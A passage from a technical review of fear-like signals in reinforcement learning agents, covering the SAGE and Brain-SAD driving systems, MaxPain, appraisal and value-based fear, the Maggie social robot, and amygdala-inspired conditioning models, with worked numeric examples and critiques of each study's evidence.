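### When fear triggers a takeover

SAGE's world model is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Each network predicts the next state and a safety cost, and also outputs a spread that indicates how far off its prediction may be. Fear is a weighted sum:

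F = β·c + (1 − β)·u

Here c is the predicted probability of a safety violation such as a collision, u is the uncertainty on a similar scale, and β sets their relative weight. SAGE also computes this sum for simulated steps further ahead.

If β is 0.7, the predicted cost is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.6, then F = 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.39. The expert takes over if F is above a threshold τ. With τ at 0.3 the expert would take over, and with τ at 0.5 the agent would keep driving.

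The threshold depends on what SAGE calls curiosity, the distance between the next state the model predicted and the one that actually followed:

τ = τ_max − ρ·(τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is the recent level of curiosity, scaled from 0 to 1. If the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.5, the car in the example hands over control once ρ passes 0.55. Curiosity usually means an attraction to the unfamiliar, as it does in the 2025 system, but in SAGE it makes the agent ask for help sooner.

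A single fear score cannot distinguish a known danger from an unknown one. With β at 0.7, a car that predicts a 56% chance of a crash and is certain of that prediction also scores 0.39. A car should brake or swerve at once for a known danger, but it might only need to slow down and see more for an unknown one. Under these settings, uncertainty alone can never bring in the expert, because an agent that is completely uncertain but predicts no harm scores exactly 0.3.

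The uncertainty term may also miss what the agent does not know. The SAGE researchers intend it to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but they compute it by averaging the spreads that the networks output. Suppose five networks predict that the gap to the next car will be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, each with a spread of half a metre. The average spread is half a metre, the same as if all five had predicted 6. The formula leaves out the disagreement among the predictions, which would show that the ensemble doesn't know the answer. Networks may well output wider spreads in unfamiliar scenes, but their training doesn't force them to.

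Curiosity partly makes up for this because it responds to wrong predictions, but only after the error has occurred. The first surprise on a new road therefore comes before the threshold can drop, just as the fear field gave no protection on the first slip.

Once the expert takes control, it keeps it for a short time so that a fluctuating fear signal doesn't switch control back and forth. SAGE then trains the policy to imitate the expert's actions. It weights each example by e raised to the power of the estimated value of the expert's action minus that of the agent's. The weight is 1 if the two values are equal, about 7.4 if the expert's is higher by 2, and about 0.14 if it is lower by 2. The agent can therefore largely ignore an expert it has surpassed, provided its value estimates are right.

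### Why a limit on average fear is not enough

SAGE also uses fear in ordinary learning. It subtracts λF from the estimated value of what comes next and adjusts λ as it goes. If F₀ is the designer's limit on average fear, the simplest form of the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + k·(average fear − F₀))

where k is a small step size. If F₀ is 0.2, average fear is 0.35 and k is 0.1, each update raises λ by 0.015.

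But average fear can stay low even when a few steps are very dangerous. If fear is 0.05 on 99 steps out of 100 and 0.95 on the remaining one, the average is about 0.06, well under the limit. λ then falls to zero, and fear no longer affects what the policy learns, even about the dangerous step. The takeover rule avoids this problem because it compares the fear at each step with the threshold.

### Does the crash penalty hold?

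SAGE's other protection is its large negative learning target for a safety violation, −c*. The researchers derive how large c* must be for every route that ends in a crash to score below every safe one. They assume that once the car is on course for a violation, it happens within at most H steps. With rewards between r_min and r_max and fear between 0 and 1, they set

c* = (r_max − r_min)/(γᴴ(1 − γ)) + λ/γᴴ − r_max/(1 − γ)

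The derivation wrongly subtracts the fear penalty only once per route, whereas the learning rule subtracts λF at every step. The rule therefore penalizes a safe drive far more than the derivation does if fear stays high for a long time.

With γ = 0.9, λ = 2, H = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a crash penalty of 10.3. In this example, a safe route earns 0.5 at every step forever, while a reckless one earns 1 for five steps and crashes on the sixth. Fear is 0.8 at every step on both routes.

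| Route | Value if fear counts once | Value if fear counts at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.4 | −11.0 |
| Reckless | −3.6 | −9.5 |

Under the rule the agent learns from, crashing is the better choice because it ends the fear. Agents with single-image fear learned to walk into the road for the same reason. Dividing the middle term of the formula by 1 − γ restores the guarantee and raises the penalty in this example to about 41.

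How much this matters in practice depends on how much fear safe driving produces. With fear at 0.1 on both routes, the safe one scores 3.0 and the other −2.9. The guarantee fails when the model predicts danger everywhere, and λ is then likely to be high too, because average fear is above its limit.

### What SAGE's driving tests show

The SAGE study used 500 short traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers also made harder versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. The table shows results on the test scenes, averaged over five training sessions. SAC, the algorithm from the parking study, has no fear signal.

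| Method | Expert takeovers in training | Collisions, recorded traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Speed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL | No | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | Yes | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE had less than a third as many collisions as SAC in adversarial traffic while driving only about 5% slower, so it did not avoid crashes simply by driving very slowly.

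SAGE also learned from an expert during training, so its results cannot be attributed to fear alone. The researchers did not test SAGE without the expert, or with an expert that stepped in at random moments or by a simple rule. FNI-RL provides stronger evidence that fear helps, because it cut collisions by about 15 percentage points without an expert, but the adversary may account for part of that gain.

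The penalties for crashing differed too. In these scenes, the ordinary reward subtracted 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. It added 1 for each unit of forward progress. SAGE replaced the target for either violation with −c*. A plain learner with the same crash penalty would have been a useful comparison, as in the original tests of intrinsic fear.

The expert's advantage is clearest in a test of changing routes. Cars practised one long route for 1,000 runs and then switched to another, with unfamiliar junctions and new vehicles such as fire engines and buses. After the switch, SAC and FNI-RL succeeded less often and had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance fell much less and recovered sooner. As intended, its fear signal rose straight after the switch and the expert took over more often, then the takeovers declined. But SAGE's expert had already trained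 on the new route, and the other two learners had no such help. The expert did not drive during evaluation, so SAGE's results reflect what the car itself had learned.

In another test, a parked truck hid a pedestrian from the car. The car sensed only the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, its own speed, and the position of its goal. It could not detect the pedestrian until the last moment, so any earlier fear had to be a response to the truck. A plain deep Q-learner still had collisions late in training, whereas SAGE learned a steadier response. SAGE's expert in this test had learned from human demonstrations and corrections.

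### Tests on a real robot

Tests on a small ground vehicle come closer to separating the effect of fear from that of expert help, because two of the rival methods also learned from human corrections. The vehicle had to get through a narrow gap, go round a barrier and avoid an obstacle that moved in two different patterns. It attempted each task 20 times with each method.

SAGE succeeded in all 80 attempts and SAC in 47. HG-DAgger, which imitates an expert who steps in when needed, succeeded in 70, and Multi-Hug RL, which combines human guidance with reinforcement learning, in 67. These two methods use human help but no fear signal, and they achieved about two thirds of SAGE's improvement over SAC. Fear may explain the rest, although the methods also differ in how they learn. A conventional planner that does not learn succeeded in all 40 attempts with fixed obstacles but only 18 of 40 with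 moving ones.

The robot's fear also had a different source from the car's. Its designers wrote a safety cost that was zero when the nearest obstacle in front was at least a metre away and rose to 1 at half a metre. The world model could therefore learn about danger from near misses alone. This is a big advantage on real hardware, but it means the designers had already specified what to fear, much as with the hand-written penalty for being near pillars.

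Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the robot also improved on its expert. The expert usually stopped abruptly when the obstacle vehicle cut across its path, but the robot eventually learned to steer behind the obstacle.

The SAGE paper acknowledges that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, so the expert may take over too late or unnecessarily. A fleet of cars would also need an expert available at all times, and takeovers are most frequent when the cars are somewhere new.

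### A second policy for emergencies

Brain-SAD, which appeared in September 2026, replaces the outside expert with a second policy inside the agent. Its fear formula is almost the same as SAGE's. Rong and colleagues average the predicted collision risk and the uncertainty over several networks and simulated steps, and the uncertainty is again an average of spreads.

Fear then feeds two running signals. One stands for nervousness and the other for calmness, and the researchers name them after norepinephrine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers:

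nervousness = a·(previous nervousness) + b·F

calmness = a′·(previous calmness) + b′·(1 − F)

A long-term policy for ordinary driving takes control when calmness is higher, and an emergency policy takes control when nervousness is higher. The system learns the constants from experience. If all four are 0.5 and both signals start at 0.5, a jump in fear to 0.9 raises nervousness to 0.7 and lowers calmness to 0.3, so the emergency policy takes over. If fear then drops to 0.3, the two signals are equal after one step, and calmness is higher after two. The memory keeps the car from switching back too early, as SAGE's minimum takeover time does.

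The long-term policy simulates the consequences of several candidate actions before it adjusts its preferences. For each action it estimates the future reward Q and a fear cost Ψ, which mixes the predicted fear with a learned estimate of long-run safety costs. It then reweights the actions:

new preference ∝ old preference × exp((Q − λΨ)/η)

where η controls how sharply the preferences can change. Suppose holding speed has a Q of 10 and a fear cost of 0.9, braking has a Q of 8 and a fear cost of 0.1, and the policy starts out indifferent between them. With λ = 0 and η = 1, it would hold speed 88% of the time. With λ = 5, the scores become 5.5 and 7.5, and it brakes 88% of the time.

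The emergency policy is quicker because it does not simulate anything. It identifies nearby vehicles that are getting closer and calculates how hard the car must brake for each one. If a vehicle 10 metres away is closing at 6 metres per second and the car must keep a gap of 4 metres, the car must decelerate at 6²/(2 × (10 − 4)) = 3 metres per second squared. The policy then picks the action closest to its first choice that meets the strictest braking requirement and stays within fixed limits on steering and acceleration. Rong and colleagues call these limits a fear boundary, but the boundary comes from a stopping-distance formula, and the fear signal only determines when this policy controls the car.

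### Which parts of Brain-SAD help

Rong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, which the SAGE researchers did not do. The results below come from three training rounds of 150 runs each, in which the car had to cross a busy simulated junction. A run counted as a success if it ended without a collision.

| Version | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.6% | 22.3 s |
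| Both policies, random switching | 96.0% | 28.6 s |
| Long-term policy only | 97.3% | 29.8 s |
| Long-term policy only, no fear cost | 93.6% | 29.8 s |
| Emergency policy only | 93.3% | 23.3 s |
| Emergency policy only, no braking demand | 92.0% | 24.2 s |
| Emergency policy only, no limits at all | 82.0% | 26.4 s |

The emergency policy made the car faster but barely safer. The full system had 11 collisions in 450 runs, compared with 12 for the long-term policy alone, and finished in a quarter less time.

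Removing the fear cost, Ψ, from the long-term policy raised collisions from 12 to 29. This supports counting danger against reward, but Ψ also includes the ordinary safety costs, so the test does not show that predicted fear helps beyond those costs. The largest drop followed removing the fixed limits on steering and acceleration, which are unrelated to fear.

The best evidence for the fear signal itself comes from the choice between policies. Without the simulated future, the system switched policies more or less at random, and collisions rose from 11 to 18 at this junction and from 6 to 21 at a simpler one. Removing either of the fear formula's two terms, collision risk or uncertainty, lowered success by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. However, random switching is a weak baseline. A rule that switched to the emergency policy whenever a collision was less than two seconds away would have been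 a stronger test.

All of Brain-SAD's tests took place in SUMO. In the busy junction test, the sudden emergency was a car that turned in at the 39th second, but every method's average run was shorter than that. Unless the clock was already running when the learner's car set off, most runs ended before the emergency began. The tests also cannot show whether fear outlasts a long period of safe driving, because no crash ever left the replay buffer, which held a million steps when a round had at most 90,000.

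Brain-SAD also drove with smaller margins than some of the systems it was compared with. At the busy junction, its median time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their course and speed, was 1.0 second. The safest system on this measure, which uses a language model and a set of driving rules, had a median of 1.7 seconds. Rong and colleagues describe their car's driving as somewhat aggressive and attribute this to confidence. Smaller margins may be worthwhile in a simulator with predictable traffic, but the car would have little time to react if a real driver braked unexpectedly.

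### Does fear need to consider the action?

Rong and colleagues object that FNI-RL computes fear from the current state alone, so similar states produce similar fear regardless of what the car does next. If so, fear could not help the car choose an action at that moment, because subtracting the same amount from every action's value leaves their ranking unchanged, as with Φ(s) in potential-based shaping.

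Fear of a state can still affect actions. Intrinsic fear also scores states, and in the wall example it taught the car to brake because holding speed led to the feared state and braking did not. The car needed one update to learn this. With a fear signal that depends on the action, the car can compare braking with holding speed before it has tried either, which matters most in a new scene.

It is also unclear how well the objection fits FNI-RL. Rong and colleagues themselves write FNI-RL's fear as a function of both state and action, and they cite He and colleagues for their own ensemble of world models, which takes the action as an input. The objection does not apply to SAGE, whose predictions also depend on the action.

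Brain-SAD had a higher success rate than FNI-RL in all three tests that compared them: 97.6% against 96.7% at the busy junction, 97.1% against 93.5% at a harder one, and 94.0% against 92.2% on a drive through six junctions in a row. But Brain-SAD also has an emergency policy, a braking formula and a different way of updating its preferences, so these results do not test the objection. To test the objection, the researchers would have to run Brain-SAD with a fear signal that ignores the action and leave everything else the same.

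## Fear in agents built around needs, appraisal and value

In SAGE and Brain-SAD, fear comes from predicted collisions. An older line of research starts from psychologists' theories of emotion and derives fear from an agent's bodily needs, how it judges events against its goals, or a running estimate of its prospects.

Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning. For each, they asked what the agent computes an emotion from and what the emotion then changes. Many agents compute emotions from bodily needs, such as keeping a battery charged to near a set level. Others use appraisal, the evaluation of an event against the agent's goals, or the value estimates that reinforcement learning already produces. A few wire an emotion directly to a sensor. "Fear" therefore varies a great deal from agent to agent.

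| Source of the signal | What raises fear in one published agent |
|---|---|
| Bodily needs | Pain from collisions |
| Bodily needs | Low energy combined with homesickness |
| Needs and appraisal | Pain combined with novelty |
| Value | The worst estimate ever recorded for an action |
| Value | An anticipated drop in value |
| Reward | Growing punishment |
| Social appraisal | Cheating while others cooperate |

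Fear of having cheated sounds more like guilt.

An emotion can change the agent's reward, the state on which it bases its choices, its learning settings or its choice of action, or it can serve only as a display for people. Some of these effects could make an agent less safe. In one of the surveyed agents, the discount factor equals 1 minus fear. If fear rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the discounted value of a 10-point penalty five steps ahead falls from 3.3 points to 0.3. The agent then gives less weight to a danger it could still avoid, whereas intrinsic fear would make it give more.

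### Bodily needs

Gadanho and Hallam's robot, first described in 1998, was one of the earliest to learn from emotions of this kind. Its hunger rises while it finds no food, its pain when it collides with things, and its restlessness when it makes no progress. *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model* (Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues, 2017) explains how a small neural network turns such readings into emotions. The network has one unit each for fear, anger, happiness and sadness. The readings feed these units directly, and also feed a "hormone" layer that adjusts the connections to the units and so affects which emotion dominates.

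Pain raises fear, but less so if the robot is hungry or restless. A collision might raise fear to 0.8 in a well-fed robot, above every other emotion, but only to 0.4 in a hungry one, below a sadness of 0.5 caused by low energy. The robot's reward is higher when its dominant emotion is positive, so it learns to avoid whatever frightens it. According to Moerland and colleagues, the robot earned more reward and avoided collisions better with emotions than without. But all four emotions shaped the reward together, so this result does not show what fear contributed.

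Pacella and colleagues object that the designers fixed the emotions in advance, with one unit for each, so the network learned only when to activate them. In their own experiment, no unit stood for fear. Simulated robots met a series of identical objects and had to keep or discard each one. A wrong choice brought an electric shock that shortened the robot's life, and the objects' appearance didn't show whether the surroundings were safe. The researchers bred the most successful robots over many generations, and the robots evolved to sample a few objects and then switch to the behavior that suited a safe or a dangerous place. They did best with a unit that tracked time. Calling this change in behavior fear is the researchers' interpretation.

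Maggie, a wheeled social robot at a Spanish university, learned what to fear by interacting with real visitors. Its needs were energy, entertainment, calm and company. In *An autonomous social robot in fear*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs defined its wellbeing as 100 minus the sum of its unmet needs and used the change in wellbeing as its reward. One visitor, Perico, was always kind. Another, Alvaro, was usually kind but occasionally hit or insulted the robot, which added 10 points to its need for company.

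Ordinary Q-learning would not teach the robot to avoid Alvaro. He harmed it in 5 of 37 interactions during training. If a kind interaction is worth 12 points and a harmful one costs 10, the average is still about +9. The researchers therefore stored a second estimate that records the worst outcome:

Q_worst ← min(Q_worst, r + γ·V_worst(s′))

Here V_worst(s′) is the highest of the worst-case estimates in the next state. A state counts as dangerous once Q_worst falls below −10. After 182 actions, another blow from Alvaro lowered Q_worst to −11.2, and from then on his presence triggered fear.

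Fear then replaced the strongest need in the robot's state description, so the robot learned separate action values for frightening situations. Although nobody had programmed it to flee or freeze, it learned to leave for its charging station or the music player, whichever was further from Alvaro. In another experiment, where the visitors followed the robot and left only when its inactivity bored them, it learned to stay still.

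The researchers then ran the robot for about 80 minutes with fear and 80 minutes without.

| Measure | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with Alvaro | 23 | 0 |
| Harmful interactions | 6 | 0 |
| Average wellbeing | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| Time with wellbeing above 85 | 65% | 69.5% |
| Time without a pressing need | 72% | 78% |

Fear clearly changed what Maggie did, but the robot gave up 17 harmless interactions to avoid six harmful ones. The researchers attribute the small fall in average wellbeing to their scoring, which counts fear as an extra need. Each kind of session was run only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

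Maggie's fear also never fades, because a stored minimum can only go down. Castro-González and colleagues acknowledge that a person who hit the robot in its first hour would still frighten it after days of kindness, and compare this to a phobia or post-traumatic stress. They suggest a more flexible version for future work.

### Pain as a separate stream

An agent with a single value estimate can offset an injury against later gains. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a separate punishment system could instead set a limit on losses. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, proposed an algorithm of this type, called MaxPain. It learns the most reward the agent could still collect and, separately, the most pain it could still suffer:

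reward target = r + γ·max Q_r(s′, a′)

pain target = p + γ·max Q_p(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and p is the amount of pain at that step. The agent scales and combines the two estimates so that it prefers actions with high reward and low pain.

The car that crashed three times in the earlier example shows what this adds. Suppose its reward estimates start as before, its pain estimates start at zero, a crash causes 10 points of pain, and the car subtracts its pain estimates from its reward estimates. After the first crash, the pain estimate for holding speed in the near state is 5. On the second run, the car holds its speed in the far state again, and the pain target for that action is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The action's pain estimate rises halfway to that target, to 2.25, while its reward estimate falls to 20.35. The difference is 18.1, below the 19 for braking, so the car brakes on the third run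 and crashes twice instead of three times.

The pain stream updates from the worst action in the near state, so one crash is enough to make the whole state look painful. A larger crash penalty in a single stream could not have this effect, because the ordinary update uses the best-looking action.

The drawback is that the pain estimates are permanently pessimistic. A robot that walks safely along a ledge every day keeps a high pain estimate there, because the estimate is calculated as if the robot will take the most painful action available. How much this matters depends on how much weight the designer gives to pain.

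Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report that MaxPain learned faster and behaved much more safely early in learning. The reported gains do not depend on whether one calls predicted pain "fear".

Later versions use neural networks. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes one for a small wheeled robot in simulated mazes. A classifier compares how strongly the goal-seeking and pain-seeking policies favour an action and sends each stretch of experience to one of two replay buffers. The method navigated the mazes better than the methods it was compared with. Separate buffers might also keep painful experience from getting lost among safe steps, much as the danger buffer does in intrinsic fear. *Regularized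 Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for training the two streams largely independently and combining them only at the end.

### Appraisal

According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event. The same exam frightens a student who has not prepared and leaves a well-prepared one relaxed. Psychologists describe these evaluations by dimensions such as how expected an event is, how much it matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or harms them, and how well the person can cope.

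A designer has to turn these ideas into numbers for a robot. One formula in the survey by Moerland and colleagues sets goal relevance to 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. Goal relevance is 0.2 for a robot four steps from its charger and 0.5 for a robot one step away. Suppose each robot's world model predicts a 60% chance that a trolley will block the way. If fear equals the probability of the harmful event times its relevance, fear is 0.12 for the distant robot and 0.30 for the nearby one.

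Once the trolley appears, a higher predicted likelihood lowers fear instead of raising it. If the model had rated the trolley 60% likely, surprise is 0.4, and multiplying it by the nearby robot's relevance of 0.5 gives a fear of 0.20. If the model had rated it 5% likely, surprise is 0.95 and fear is 0.475. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, distinguishes the worrying form of fear from the startled form and notes that worry develops later in children than simple distress. An agent needs both formulas, because if its fear rose only with surprise, it would have no fear of a crash it fully expected.

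Measuring relevance by distance is crude too, since a trolley could wreck a robot far from its charger. Other dimensions are even harder to define. Researchers have measured an agent's sense of control by how often it has visited a state, how often it succeeds, or whether a better state is within reach, and these measures can easily give different results.

Appraisals can guide attention as well as learning. Sigma, a general model of cognition, uses expectedness and desirability to direct its attention, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Emotion*. In reinforcement learning, designers usually add appraisals to the reward. Marinier and Laird's 2008 agent, for example, learned to navigate mazes faster with appraisals such as suddenness, relevance and control. But Moerland and colleagues criticize the comparison because the agent's estimate of relevance used the distance to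 the goal, which the comparison agent did not have. The agent also never combined its appraisals into a signal called fear, so the result supports, at most, the use of appraisals in general.

### Fear as an expected loss

Reinforcement learning agents already estimate the value of a state, and this estimate falls when their prospects worsen. Broekens suggests that the learned value resembles hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative. Moerland and colleagues model fear as an anticipated drop in value. Their agent simulates what could happen next and looks for outcomes worse than its current estimate.

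Suppose a robot is about to cross a slippery slope. The rest of the run is worth 10 if it keeps its footing and −20 if it slips. The chance of slipping is 20%, and discounting is small enough to ignore. The value of the robot's current state is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Keeping its footing would be 6 better than this estimate, and slipping would be 24 worse. Weighted by probability, hope is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and fear is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. The two are equal because the estimate is an average, so the possible gains and losses around it balance.

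| Situation | Value of the state | Fear as negative value | Fear as anticipated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of slipping | 4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 5% chance, after practice | 8.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Certain to slip | −20 | 20 | 0 |

Neither definition covers every case. If fear is a negative value, a robot does not fear a risky slope as long as crossing it is worthwhile on average. Defining fear as an anticipated drop in value fails when disaster is certain, because the estimate has already fallen. The second definition gives more sensible results during practice, when fear fades but does not vanish. The anticipated drop also stays the same if a designer adds a constant to every reward. In a task with no end, that change could raise every value above zero and eliminate fear under the first definition without changing the best policy.

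In the model by Moerland and colleagues, fear had no effect on what the agent learned or did. They classify it as an epiphenomenon, a by-product that could still show people what the agent expects. Emotion also had no effect on the agent in a 2014 model by Jacobs and colleagues, which reproduced extinction and the way emotions fade with repetition. Comparing the signal with human or animal emotion in this way cannot show that it is useful to the agent.

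The signal would change behavior only if the agent used it to choose actions. Without it, the robot would choose the slope, worth 4, over a safe path worth 3. Subtracting half of the anticipated drop would reduce the slope's score to 1.6, so the robot would take the path. It would earn less on average but would avoid the chance of a fall.

### A signal from human drivers

McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict a person's pulse response from what that person saw during simulated driving. They used its predictions as a reward, which requires no formula for fear. An agent with this reward learned faster and had fewer collisions during training than one without the physiological signal.

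Such an agent also misses dangers that people overlook. A driver who has not noticed a patch of ice stays calm, so a signal that predicts the driver's pulse would not reflect the danger.

### Recent emotion-inspired learners

Newer designs often combine several emotions to adapt to change. *Biologically-inspired emotional processing for adaptive decision-making in non-stationary environments* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an agent with eight signals, including fear, joy, curiosity and shame. The agent also has a memory for surprising events and a learning rate that rises with surprise. Fear starts when a reward is more than 0.15 lower than the previous one, and it discourages the actions that led to the drop.

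The agent made 200 choices among five options whose average rewards changed over time. Kim and Kang compared it with several simpler methods. The strongest of these was UCB, which favours options that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. The figures are average rewards over 3,600 runs.

| Change in the best option | Emotional agent | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden switch | 0.819 | 0.769 |
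| A switch every 40 choices | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Switches at random times | 0.762 | 0.674 |

The emotional agent won two of the three comparisons, but its emotions may have contributed little. When Kim and Kang removed all eight emotion signals in the sudden-switch task, the average reward rose by 0.05%, less than the variation between sets of runs. Removing the emotions, the memory and the adaptive learning rate together lowered it by only 2.24%, to about 0.801. Nearly two thirds of the lead over UCB therefore came from something else in the agent's design. Kim and Kang emphasise that the parts work together, since removing all three also slowed recovery from the switch by 42%. They also acknowledge that the agent may have received extra information about the changes in the random-switch task.

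The fear signal in particular seems too sensitive. Kim and Kang chose the 0.15 threshold to exceed routine variation, but the rewards in two of the tasks have a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between two such rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so fear would start after roughly one choice in four even if nothing has changed and the agent keeps choosing the same option.

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, uses stress, curiosity and confidence to adjust a PPO learner. No signal has the name fear. Stress is the closest, but it responds to failure that has already happened. It is a running average of the amounts by which outcomes fall short of the agent's predictions, and it raises the learning rate:

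learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5·tanh(stress))

The function tanh levels off at 1, so stress can multiply the learning rate by at most six.

Tiwari tested the agent on Cart-Pole. After 500 runs, he tripled gravity and doubled the weight of the pole. The agent recovered in about 45 runs, whereas ordinary PPO never did. The comparison was uneven because PPO's learning rate had by then decayed to 0.00001, while the stressed agent's rose to 0.0018, 180 times as high. A PPO agent with a constant learning rate would have been a fairer comparison. A version of Tiwari's agent without the stress adjustment also failed, which is better evidence that the faster learning helped.

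After the agent had recovered, its stress settled at about 4 instead of subsiding. By the formula, this keeps the learning rate at almost six times its base level. A high learning rate also makes each update disturb earlier learning more, so prolonged stress could make an agent forget a rare disaster sooner.

Li and colleagues rate the maturity of the whole field in their 2025 survey. They class emotion-like signals that arise from an agent's rewards as "early", which means single-laboratory prototypes that nobody has replicated. Their example is a humanoid robot that moves more cautiously as its battery runs down. They class needs that produce self-preserving behavior as "absent", a rating that is hard to reconcile with Maggie or with Gadanho and Hallam's robot.

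Li and colleagues also give reasons not to build such signals at all. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo work without emotions, and an agent with negative emotions might attend to its own internal state at the expense of its task. For example, Maggie, a companion robot, left whenever one of its two visitors arrived. Li and colleagues conclude that narrow tools don't need emotions. For more autonomous systems, they favour mild, bounded signals that an outside control can switch off, and they warn against unregulated fear.

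### Is "fear" only a new name?

A sceptic could replace the word "fear" with its formula in any of these agents without changing the agent's behaviour. Maggie's fear is a stored minimum that has crossed a threshold, and a negative state value is an ordinary part of reinforcement learning. Kim and Kang themselves call their emotion labels convenient shorthand.

Broekens takes this objection seriously and gives an example from appraisal. One model defines an agent's control as the value of its current state minus the value of the next. Control could just as plausibly be defined as the difference between the best and worst values available next, which measures how much the agent's choice matters. There is no mathematical reason to call one of these quantities control rather than the other.

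Broekens treats each label as a hypothesis that tests can reject. Any signal called fear should show extinction, for example, so fear of a slippery slope should lessen after each safe crossing. The anticipated drop in value passes that test if the robot's estimate of the risk falls with practice. Maggie's fear fails it, because kindness never raises the stored minimum. Broekens adds that a label can be useful even if the signal never affects the agent's choices. People know what it means to be afraid while learning something, so a robot that shows fear when its estimates fall would be easier to understand.

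Answering this question requires shared tests, and the field has hardly any. Broekens called for a common set of scenarios. Moerland and colleagues found no emotional scenario that another group had reproduced, and many papers left out details needed for replication. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that standard measures for comparing emotional systems were still absent.

Researchers can also choose an emotion's name after training. Williams and colleagues did this in 2015 with a navigating robot, in a study that Moerland and colleagues single out for praise. They trained two units to adjust the robot's navigation settings, then named each unit after examining what it had learned. The unit they named "happy" responded to progress and control, and made the robot drive faster. The unit they named "fear" responded to pain and novelty, and made the robot slow down and give more weight to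 local costs when planning its route. The names had no effect on how the robot drove, but they described roles that the units had acquired because those roles were useful.

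## Controllers modelled on the amygdala

In the controllers covered here, each part of the program stands for a brain area, and the connections roughly follow those that anatomists have found in animals. Researchers can therefore remove a part and check whether the model fails in the same way as an animal with damage to that area. Driving systems such as FNI-RL are also described as inspired by the amygdala, but they compute fear with ordinary world models.

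### Two routes to the amygdala

When a rat hears a tone, the signal passes through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. From there it can reach the amygdala directly or through the auditory cortex, which analyses sounds in more detail. In 1995 Jorge Armony, Joseph LeDoux and colleagues built a neural network model of fear conditioning with both routes. Two of its four groups of units represent the thalamus, one represents the auditory cortex and one represents the amygdala.

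Within each group, the most active unit suppresses the others, so different units come to respond to different tones. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter give the learning rule for their own version of the network in *A neurocomputational amygdala model of auditory fear conditioning*. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active, and a shock simply adds activity. The rule then rescales each unit's incoming weights so that they add up to 1.

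Suppose an amygdala unit has a weight of 0.5 for a high tone and 0.5 for a low one. The high tone alone activates it to 0.5, and a shock adds 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.2, pairing the high tone with a shock raises that tone's weight to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68, or 0.58 after rescaling. Without the shock, the rescaled weight would be only 0.55. Weights for tones paired with shocks therefore grow faster.

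After conditioning, the 1995 network responded most strongly to tones near the one paired with a shock and less to tones further away, as rats do. In *Stimulus generalization of fear responses*, Armony, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used the network to predict how losing the auditory cortex would affect this pattern. Fear did not spread to more tones when they removed the cortex from the network or when they damaged it in rats, even though the remaining direct route carries cruder information.

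LeDoux (2003) reviews evidence that either the direct route or the cortical route can support conditioning to a simple tone, and that the cortical route learns more slowly. However, some lesion studies cast doubt on the direct route, and researchers still dispute its importance.

The network's success at conditioning is weak evidence that the brain needs both routes. Lowe, Humphries and Ziemke (2009) rebuilt the network in *The dual-route hypothesis* and found that a minimal version without the two routes still learned to respond to the tone paired with a shock, though a modified version with both learned a stronger response. The lesion result is better evidence for the network, because data from rats could have contradicted it.

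The learning rule also cannot detect when an expected shock does not come. In the example, the tone's connection still strengthened slightly when the tone played without a shock, so playing it alone would not produce extinction.

### An association that survives extinction

Morén and Balkenius (2000), in *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala*, presented a simpler model that does show extinction. It has one part for the amygdala and another for the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Morén (2002), in *Emotion and Learning*, gives the equations in full. Each cue i has a strength Sᵢ, an amygdala weight Vᵢ and an orbitofrontal weight Wᵢ:

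A = sum of SᵢVᵢ

O = sum of SᵢWᵢ

response = A − O

If R is the strength of the event that follows, such as a shock, the amygdala weights change by

ΔVᵢ = α·Sᵢ·max(0, R − A)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with one difference: the weights can never fall. Morén's reason is that a learned danger is expensive to retest, so an animal does better to keep the association and suppress it when it does not apply. The suppression comes from the orbitofrontal weights, which can move both ways:

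ΔWᵢ = β·Sᵢ·(max(0, A − R) − O) if the event occurs

ΔWᵢ = β·Sᵢ·max(0, A − O) if it does not

Morén set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 and started each V at 0.1. With those settings, a single cue and a shock, each of strength 1, give the following results.

| Stage | V | W | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After 10 pairings | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After 5 cues without a shock | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
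| After 3 more pairings | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

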